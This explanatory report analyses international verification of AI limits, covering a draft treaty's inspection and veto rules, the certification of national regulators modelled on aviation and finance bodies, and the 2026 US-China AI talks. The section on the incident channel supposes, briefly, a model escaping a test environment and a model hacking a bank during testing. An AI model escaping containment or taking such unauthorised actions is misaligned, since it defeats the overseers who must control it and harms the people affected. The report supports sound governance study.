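National intelligence agencies would do much of the searching. The treaty would encourage but not require states to share what they find, and it would forbid them to obstruct one another's satellites. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the technical body its own spies, which they considered unprecedented and unnecessary. The body would instead receive reports from governments and whistleblowers, and it would have to pass everything on to the United States and China unfiltered.

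### From a tip to a decision

Suppose a refrigeration engineer sees racks of servers in a cold store in a country that has joined the treaty but has no seat on the Council. The racks hold 400 unregistered H100s, which could complete a forbidden run in 29 days at half speed.

The engineer reports this through a confidential channel. The treaty forbids retaliation and requires member states to offer whistleblowers asylum. The technical body compares the address with its register and with chip sales records, then sends the report to the US and Chinese governments, whose agencies can add satellite images or an informant's account.

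Any member can now ask the host government for an explanation. The host has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. This process would suit an honest mistake, such as a university buying one server too many, but it would also warn a guilty host. The 400 chips fit in 50 servers, which a few people could load onto trucks overnight, and the treaty gives nobody the right to search vehicles leaving the site during those five days.

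A government that suspected deliberate cheating would do better to ask the Council for a challenge inspection straight away. If the United States and China both agree, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. But the draft doesn't specify a deadline for the Council's decision or what happens if the host keeps rejecting the proposed inspectors.

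The inspectors give the Council only information relevant to the treaty. The Council then decides whether the host broke the rules. It can demand extra monitoring, make the host give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities.

If the cold store were in China, China could block both the inspection and any finding against it, because the draft does not bar an accused Council member from voting. The United States could do the same for a site in Ohio. The accuser would then have only its own intelligence to rely on and would still face the disclosure dilemma.

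The treaty allows a member to take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" without asking the Council first. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and the accused and the accuser again each have a veto. The threat of such action might deter a small country, but the United States is unlikely to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons because of an engineer's report. Between the two leading powers, the arrangement resembles the INF Treaty, with inspectors at declared sites and national intelligence everywhere else. A refused inspection would at least be a warning sign. Scher and colleagues also rely on each country running its own verification as a backup.

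The treaty caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. That is enough to follow up on strong leads, but searching the electricity grid for small hidden clusters could take thousands of visits.

### Countries that stay outside

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. Those countries could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though members could stop this too. Scher and colleagues hope that access to chips would persuade most countries to join. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which IAEA inspectors visit through an agreement with the United States.

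MIRI argues that the treaty could work without every country joining, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, factories and cloud services could detect and deter projects elsewhere. The argument is strong as long as dangerous AI needs many advanced chips. But in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy calls an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because AI's spread is so hard to control.

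### Comparison with the nuclear and chemical inspectorates

The draft borrows from two existing inspectorates, the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| | IAEA | OPCW | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and promote peaceful nuclear technology | Verify the destruction of chemical weapons and inspect the chemical industry | Monitor AI chips, training and research |
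| Staff | About 2,500, with a few hundred inspectors | About 500 | Not specified |
| Yearly budget | Over €400 million, more than a third of it for verification | Roughly €80–90 million | Not specified, but Council members would pay |
| Entry to a suspicious undeclared site | The board can demand a special inspection, but the state has to let inspectors in | Access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country | Access within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
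| Who can stop the visit | In practice, the inspected state | Three-quarters of a 41-member council, within 12 hours | The United States or China alone |
| Record | Romania invited one in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993 | No state has ever requested a challenge inspection | None |

Scher and colleagues took the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 council members vote to stop it, whereas the draft treaty requires every member of its own Council to agree before one can go ahead.

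Even so, no state has used the OPCW's stronger rule in nearly thirty years. A government that asks for an inspection has to show some of its evidence and may face a request in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim they have cleared it. When Syria used chemical weapons, the OPCW relied on fact-finding missions, and in 2018 its members also allowed it to identify the attackers. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The missions had some success, but they investigated attacks that had already happened, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to find a secret project before the project succeeded.

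The IAEA's experience with North Korea shows the value and limits of shared intelligence. In February 1993 the United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea appeared to have hidden nuclear waste. The IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal left little doubt that North Korea had something to hide, but that did not stop it from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

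An accused state has no veto on the IAEA's 35-member board. In September 2005 the board voted 22 to one, with 12 abstentions, to find that Iran had broken its obligations. The board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block sanctions. The IAEA can therefore establish a violation even if it goes unpunished, whereas under the draft treaty the United States or China could block the finding itself.

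Both inspectorates rely mainly on routine visits and monitoring. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA watches more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Their own plan would need a larger presence, at least at first. If one American and one Chinese inspector were on duty day and night at each of 1,000 data centres, and each post took five people to fill, the treaty would need 10,000 inspectors, four times the IAEA's entire staff.

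Employing 10,000 inspectors at an assumed €150,000 each would cost €1.5 billion a year. Governments could afford this, since a thousand sites with 10,000 chips each, at $30,000 a chip, would hold $300 billion worth of hardware. It would be harder to find 10,000 people who understood AI data centres and whom both countries trusted.

START I may be a better comparison. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement on frontier AI. Under the treaty, two rivals counted and inspected each other's weapons without an international agency overseeing them. But START I allowed both to keep thousands of warheads, so a small violation mattered less than one secret superintelligence would.

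### Spies, vetoes and power

Inspectors might also spy on the country they inspect. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The reports helped discredit the UN commission that ran the inspections, and the Security Council replaced it later that year.

The draft would let developers show inspectors their code and data under supervision and log what the inspectors looked at. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training facility. These rules would make it harder to steal a model, but an expert inspector could still remember a clever training method. A Japanese or French developer would also know that the technical body shared its information about training runs with two foreign governments.

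A wider complaint is that the United States and China could amend the treaty between themselves, while other members could only suggest changes. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a reason to prevent a race, but it doesn't explain why the Council should have two members instead of 15. They argue separately that a small Council could act faster and would reflect who has power over AI.

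Verification has to be fast enough to leave time for a response. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement holds only while each country can still answer a secret advance by the other. The draft allows five days for explanations, half the ten days allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention. A week's investigation would probably be fast enough for the 400 chips in the cold store. It would be too slow if a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 10,000 chips, which could complete a forbidden run in 28 hours. Such a run would not necessarily produce anything dangerous, so other countries might have longer to respond.

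A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and either send its large chip clusters abroad or disable them. A state leaving to build ASI would have strong reason to ignore these requirements. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give far more warning, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues reject this option because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

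### The burden on ordinary computing

People could keep using existing AI models under the treaty, and few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so the rules would affect many researchers far from the frontier. Companies would lose the profits from new models, and Scher and colleagues expect costs for industry and financial markets.

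The treaty could also disrupt other kinds of computing. AI chips often sit beside ordinary servers, and the draft calls for governments to separate them where possible. It leaves the definition of an AI chip to a later annex, although it states that no clear line exists. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws the lesson from nuclear treaties that definitions and mechanics are critical and very annoying to work out. An overly narrow definition would let developers train on chips it missed, and an overly broad one would require inspectors to monitor computers used for weather forecasting and film animation.

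### When the limit has to fall

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of a each year, the time it takes to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP is

t = ln(100) / ln(a).

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After 4.2 years at that rate, a training run too small to report could produce a model as capable as one the treaty forbids today. A December 2025 post on MIRI's own blog suggests that the yearly fall might be 60-fold for matching abilities that other models already have, which would shorten the time to just over a year.

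The Director-General could keep lowering the limits, but each reduction would mean that a smaller cluster was enough to violate them. That would make it harder to search for hidden chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail first.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and training across scattered sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. There may be few enough researchers to monitor. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named by six leading developers and estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

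The draft lets existing AI models keep running, which has since become another difficulty. In August 2025 these models did not seem capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much, but a year later Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster. Inspectors would now also have to check what permitted models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new model. Interviews with researchers would reveal little about work that a model did on its own.

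### Inspections without a permanent halt

Some proposals would let AI development continue for longer, or by fewer developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines one called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would still have a reason to advance in secret, so each would need to verify what the other was doing.

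Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match people across all kinds of mental work. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites together. It would have a monopoly on developing AGI, by law or in practice, and its rules would be meant to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly would require verification, because members would have to know that nobody was secretly building a rival system.

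Supporters of these plans could use many of the draft treaty's verification measures with a higher limit on training. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. Several of the eight, including the studies by Wasil and by Harack, do not call for a halt. Only the draft treaty would gather chips into monitored facilities. That step would matter less under a high limit, because the data centres worth inspecting would be large enough for satellites to find.

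## Certifying national regulators instead of inspecting every developer

Governments would not need thousands of international inspectors if each checked its own AI developers and could trust the others' results. But they have several reasons to doubt each other's checks. One proposed remedy is an international body that audits national regulators, combined with trade restrictions on countries that fail.

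### Why a government's word may not be enough

A government that regulates AI companies usually also wants them to succeed, because they bring in tax revenue and may keep the country ahead of its rivals. The companies also try to shape the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a competing bill and argued that it might create legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes after safety advocates objected. Developers' advice can improve a law, because they know a lot about which rules are practical. But a foreign government cannot easily tell whether a provision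 protects the public or the company.

Governments also use AI, and a regulator that blocks a model may take a tool away from its country's army or intelligence service. Many countries avoid this conflict by exempting defence and national security from their AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left these areas out of its survey because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents. An outsider who finds no published rule cannot tell whether a secret one exists.

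Governments can also make secret decisions about civilian models. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, President Trump has taken control of the release of powerful new models without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. In June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public use by applying export controls to them. The think tank calls the result de facto licensing. The episode shows that a government may act against its own companies, but other governments still cannot see what standard a model has to meet.

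A regulator may also be honest but too weak to find violations. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) expect large states such as the United States and China to build capable regulators, but think many smaller or poorer states could not.

A simple calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose another government puts the chance that a country's developers are breaking a rule at v. The country's regulator always reports compliance when the developers comply. When they do not, it still reports compliance in a share b of cases, because it missed the violation or chose to hide it. After a clean report, the chance of a violation is

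vb / (vb + 1 − v).

If v is 20% and b is 90%, a clean report lowers the chance only from 20% to 18%. If b is 10%, the chance falls to 2.4%. The figures are invented, but they show that an audit of the regulator has to give other states good reason to believe that b is low.

### What three American bills would reveal, and to whom

On 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

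| Bill | Who would test the models | What developers would have to meet |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

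The SAFE AI Act would regulate companies' internal work the most. Evaluators would test models before a developer used them internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute, could limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and require people to keep overseeing the work. But most of these measures would start only after 18 months, and the bill has one Republican backer. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

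*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' case for the bill. Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself" and that Americans' safety should not depend on a company's promise. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to ask why China's safety should depend on a promise from Washington.

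If the SAFE AI Act became law, three governments would know very different amounts about the same American developer.

| Question | Washington | Brussels | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone test the model before release? | Its own evaluators did | Learns from American statements and the developer's answers to the AI Office | Learns from American statements |
| What did the tests show? | Has the full results | Has what Washington or the developer shares | Has what Washington publishes |
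| Which models does the developer use only internally? | Knows those that the evaluators see | May learn nothing, since the EU AI Act may not cover them | Has no right to ask |
| What do the American armed forces run? | The Defense Department knows, though the regulator may not | Has no right to ask | Has only its own intelligence |

Beijing could read the American standards, and it would notice if Washington fined a company or blocked a release. American journalists, whistleblowers and opposition politicians would also make a cover-up harder, so American self-verification may deserve more trust than that of a state without a free press. That would not be enough for a deal between the two countries, because Washington would want equally good evidence about China.

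Putting government evaluators inside the companies might even increase Beijing's suspicion, because the officials who learned most about a model's dangerous abilities would work for a government that might want to use those abilities. Independent verification organisations would be further from the state, but that would reassure Beijing only if it believed they were.

### How certification would work

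Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions, not companies. States, companies and outside experts would first agree on minimum standards. Each country would then write them into law and enforce them through its own regulator. The IAIO would examine the law and the regulator's ability to apply it, and certify the country if both were good enough.

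In one version, national law would require three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to create and release any model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP, and would have to describe the training, data and hardware to the regulator in advance. Companies that train models on a large scale would need the second, and would have to show good security and a record of following the rules to get it. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. Their operators would have to account for every chip they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

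The weapons-test rule described earlier forbids the release of a large model until it passes a test. An inspector would want to see the model take that test, whereas an IAIO auditor would ask whether the law required it, whether the regulator had staff who could run it, and what the regulator did when a model failed.

Auditing regulators would take far fewer people. If six auditors spent two months on each of 20 jurisdictions every two years, the work would take 240 months of labour per cycle, or ten full-time posts. The draft treaty's permanent inspectors could number 10,000. This comparison leaves out the large staffs that national regulators would still need, though those staffs would work under their own laws and in their own languages.

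If a country could not afford its own regulator, the IAIO would offer to monitor companies at the government's request, but the government would still impose any penalties. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency to a company that inspects lifts and doubted that passengers would have the same confidence in a sign saying that "the owner of the house has inspected it".

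### Trade as the penalty

The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. Its members would refuse to import products if any AI in their supply chain came from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could refuse to export advanced chips there. A country that wanted to sell AI services abroad would have a strong commercial reason to regulate its developers properly.

Members might still hesitate to cut off a valuable trading partner. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making certification conditional on applying the trade restrictions. A country that kept buying from uncertified jurisdictions would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would be automatic unless governments jointly decided to stop it. The same rule would make the system fragile, because if a very large market left, other countries might prefer to keep trading with it and could abandon the restrictions one after another.

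Some evidence suggests that trade helps treaties work. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that treaties on trade and finance had usually succeeded. That success may not carry over to a safety treaty that uses trade as a punishment. However, the study also found that enforcement was the one design choice that might make other kinds of treaty more effective.

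Import restrictions would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can see where a shipment of chips came from, but not whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a pair of shoes. A company could use such a model over the internet or download its weights. Trager and colleagues accept that controlling software is harder than controlling physical goods and that the rules would have to evolve. Restrictions on chips would be easier to apply, but they would have little effect on a country that makes its own.

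Members would also need one definition of danger. In its July version, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covered the risk that a model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The EU AI Act uses training compute instead. A regulator could apply either rule correctly and still miss models that the other covers. National rules also change quickly. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill to prevent a patchwork of state rules. By December, its revised version left stronger state laws in place, and its original Republican sponsor had not signed on.

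### What audits have achieved in aviation and finance

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each country's aviation authority, not its airlines. It checks whether the authority has adequate laws, licenses pilots properly and resolves safety problems, and it publishes a score for how fully each country meets ICAO's standards. The global average has been a little under 70% in recent years. So the average country falls well short of standards it helped to write, even in an industry where almost every government wants safety.

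ICAO leaves the penalties to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign authorities itself and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, which barred Mexican airlines from adding US routes. Mexico reformed its aviation authority and regained the top rating in September 2023. Countries can also get help. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there until the country resolved it.

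Mexico gave in because its airlines needed the American market, and a small AI-producing country might do the same. It is less clear who could discipline the United States. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and other countries' regulators largely relied on its approval. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. The FAA was one of the world's most respected regulators, yet audits had not kept it from depending too heavily on a company it supervised. Foreign regulators could react to a public accident, but a developer could run a forbidden AI project for months without anyone outside noticing.

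The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, uses peer review. Experts from several members visit a country, read its laws, and interview officials and bankers. All the members then debate the experts' report. The experts rate the country's laws separately from 11 practical outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and convict money launderers. The FATF places countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list".

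In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012. Yet 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed by then scored low or moderate on getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. Peer review was good at getting governments to pass laws but much less successful at making those laws work. An AI certifier that mainly read legislation would probably certify many regulators whose rules weren't working.

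Listing countries puts pressure on them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Foreign banks charge more or withdraw when a country is listed, so the penalty does not depend on governments' willingness to impose it. AI has no equivalent yet, though insurers and large corporate customers might come to play the banks' role.

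Certificates also go out of date. In 2016 FATF evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on identifying who owns companies. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from that requirement. If a certified AI regulator similarly stopped enforcing a rule, developers could train several new models before the next audit.

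### Euratom's inspectors and Soviet objections

Aviation and finance regulators mostly want the same things as their counterparts abroad. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI, so the nuclear industry in Europe may be a better test of whether rivals would accept each other's inspections.

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six western European countries founded in 1957, uses its own inspectors to check that members do not divert civil nuclear material. While governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, Euratom's members wanted these inspections to count in place of IAEA inspections. The Soviet Union, which worried most about West Germany, objected that allies would be inspecting one another.

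Negotiators settled the dispute by keeping both inspectorates. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards but lets them sign an agreement as a group. Euratom, its seven members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA signed a group agreement in 1973, which took effect in 1977. Euratom's inspectors continued their work, and the IAEA agreed to take account of their findings. But the IAEA kept the right to make its own measurements and had to reach its own conclusion. In 1992 the two bodies began sharing equipment and dividing up routine tasks to avoid duplicating work.

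The IAEA does much more in this arrangement than ICAO or the FATF do in theirs. It judges whether Euratom is a competent inspectorate, and its own staff also enter the plants and measure the uranium. Moscow would probably have rejected a certificate based only on Euratom's rules and procedures, and Beijing and Washington have similar reasons to reject such a certificate for each other's AI regulators.

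Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, found another solution in 1991 by creating a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to check the other's plants. Neither state therefore has to trust its neighbour's regulator. The IAEA also verifies both countries. A similar exchange would suit two AI powers that worried more about each other's compliance than about leaks.

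### Direct and indirect verification

Harack and colleagues call verification direct when a state or an international body examines another state's activities itself, and indirect when it judges compliance through the work of a national regulator. The IAIO would verify indirectly, while the IAEA verifies directly when it takes measurements in Euratom's plants. A state could also accept review by its peers, as in the FATF, or by a third country.

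Verifiers will usually prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information, while provers will usually prefer indirect verification because the national regulator can keep their most valuable secrets from foreigners. Harack and colleagues take no position on which of the two methods states should choose.

An example with invented figures shows what a Verifier gives up. Suppose the national regulator finds 80% of violations and hides half of those it finds. International auditors then uncover 30% of the cases it hid. The share of all violations that other states learn about is

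0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 52%.

If the auditors uncovered every hidden case, the share would rise to 80%. It could not go higher, because auditors who look only at the regulator's files cannot find what the regulator missed. They could raise that limit by training the regulator's staff or recommending better methods, as ICAO did in Kyrgyzstan, but that takes time.

Under the deterrence condition used earlier, a 52% chance of detection might deter a company that could lose access to foreign markets from skipping part of a safety test, but it would not deter a state seeking a decisive military advantage. Certification therefore suits rules on commercial models much better than limits on a rival's most dangerous projects.

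The proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI, which they define as everything except systems built under the state's direct authority for sensitive uses such as defence and intelligence. They expect arms control to be slower and harder, and hope that civilian rules will provide practice for it. But the same company can build both kinds of system in the same data centre. A government could move a forbidden project under military authority, where the certifier would have no right to inspect it, and still keep its certificate.

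Even indirect verification can reveal secrets. If a regulator lowered its FLOP limit tenfold, rivals might guess that its developers had found a method ten times as efficient. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could consider a standard without hearing the technical reasons for it, much as the IAEA considers intelligence from states that protect their sources. They admit other members would find an unexplained standard less persuasive.

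States could also combine the two approaches. Auditors might choose a few models at random and repeat the regulator's tests in a neutral data centre, which would give them direct evidence about a sample without an inspector at every site. The regulator could deposit cryptographic commitments to its test records as it created the records, so that it could not change them before an audit without being detected. Harack and colleagues note that a developer could use the same verification equipment to show compliance with domestic, regional and global rules. A country that installed such equipment for its own regulator would therefore have less to build if it later agreed to foreign checks.

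### Whether the AI institutes could become auditors

The closest existing body to a future IAIO is a network of government AI institutes, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The members have run three joint tests. The second examined how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third covered agents, which can plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the test's subjects. The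 AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

These exercises produced shared testing methods, which an auditor would need. If two institutes test the same model and get different results, one of them may be careless or biased, or they may simply have phrased the questions differently. Auditors can fairly criticise a regulator's tests only after the regulators have agreed how to run them. UK AISI, the British institute, says the joint tests aim to refine best practices.

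But the institutes tested models and methods, not one another. Nobody checked whether the Japanese institute was independent of Japanese companies, or whether the French government acted on bad results. Accounts of the second and third tests name nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The network has since moved further towards science. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the renaming as a new focus on the science behind evaluations. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the United Kingdom became the network's coordinator. UK AISI (2026) still lists all ten members and links to a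 document of shared best practices.

The United States hosted the San Diego meeting through CAISI, so it has not abandoned the network. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there and promote rigorous measurement (NIST, 2026). Every member presumably represents its own country's interests, which is normal for scientific cooperation, but an auditor would sometimes have to publish findings that embarrass a powerful member.

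To become an auditor, the network would need binding standards, a right to examine its members' regulators, and agreed consequences for regulators that fail to meet the standards. Its members' institutes would also need more power at home, because an institute that tests models only with a company's permission cannot promise other countries that it has seen all of the company's models. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI much of that power over American developers.

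Judging by older bodies, the change could take from a few years to half a century. The FATF began reviewing its members in the early 1990s, soon after its founding in 1989. Governments agreed to create ICAO in 1944, but its compulsory audits started only in 1999, seven years after the FAA began assessing foreign authorities on its own. The AI network could start with modest peer review, in which institutes from two countries repeat a third institute's tests on the same model and publish any disagreement.

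Such reviews could soon help Australia, Canada, Japan and the European members rely on one another's work, since they already cooperate and have little to fear from one another. The reviews would not reassure the United States about China. China would be unlikely to accept audits by a group of American partners, for much the same reason that the Soviet Union refused to let Euratom inspect its own members. A joint Chinese and American team would also have to start without the shared methods that the network has spent two years developing.

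## The US-China talks of 2026: commitments without a way to check them

The United States and China made several promises about AI in 2026 but announced no way to check them. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to one American official, they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI.

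### What the two governments agreed

Beijing announced talks on AI safety as a formal outcome of the May summit, but Washington did not at first issue a similar statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

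After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments published lists of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) contains the same two promises but calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a new round of the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were building the channel, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

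The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' access to AI chips, including chips they rent abroad. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. That account does not mention guardrails or military AI.

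The promise about military decisions comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day.

| Promise | Source | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Both governments | Written lists, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Written lists, September |
| AI always under human control | China | Written accounts, September and November |
| Minimum guardrails | BigGo Finance | Press report, November |
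| Humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent | Television interview, November |

The political scientist Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control because they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. Each government would presumably decide what to report through the channel. If a Chinese model escaped from a test environment and Beijing kept quiet, Washington would have to find out on its own. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model hacked a Chinese bank during a test, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack.

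IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a more ambitious version, in which technical officials and company representatives take part and the two sides review each incident afterwards. It would adapt existing military channels, including a telephone link between the defence ministries. Those channels have failed in past crises. China cancelled regular talks on maritime safety in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

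### The request from inside the AI companies

Some people in the industry wanted the two governments to go further. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies backed the call, the Institute for Progress reports. They were concerned about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing their successors, and asked for the capacity to slow it through international coordination. Such coordination would have to include a way for each country to check the other.

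The Institute for Progress recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress urged Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement on pacing after the September talks. China's list of eight results did not include a slowdown.

A pacing agreement might be even harder to verify than a limit on training runs. Suppose the two countries agreed that AI could at most double the speed of their developers' research. METR's researchers had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic and still could not settle how to interpret much of the evidence on how much AI speeds up research. Chinese inspectors would probably get less access. The two countries could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the number of chips assigned to research, but developers might then make faster progress with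 the same chips.

### Testing the promise about military AI

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the military promise in three ways in the same interview, and these descriptions lead to different rules.

| Version of the promise | A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | A commander orders an attack, and drones choose their own targets |
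|---|---|---|
| Humans are involved in any military decision that AI makes | Probably a violation | Probably a violation |
| AI is not autonomous in major military actions | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| No major operation starts without a human | Allowed | Allowed |

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the commitment will work. The broadest version would forbid equipment that both navies already have, if that equipment counts as AI. The American Phalanx gun can find, track and fire at a missile by itself, because a person might react too slowly, and Chinese warships carry similar guns. The narrowest version would forbid very little, since few governments would want a machine to start a major operation on its own.

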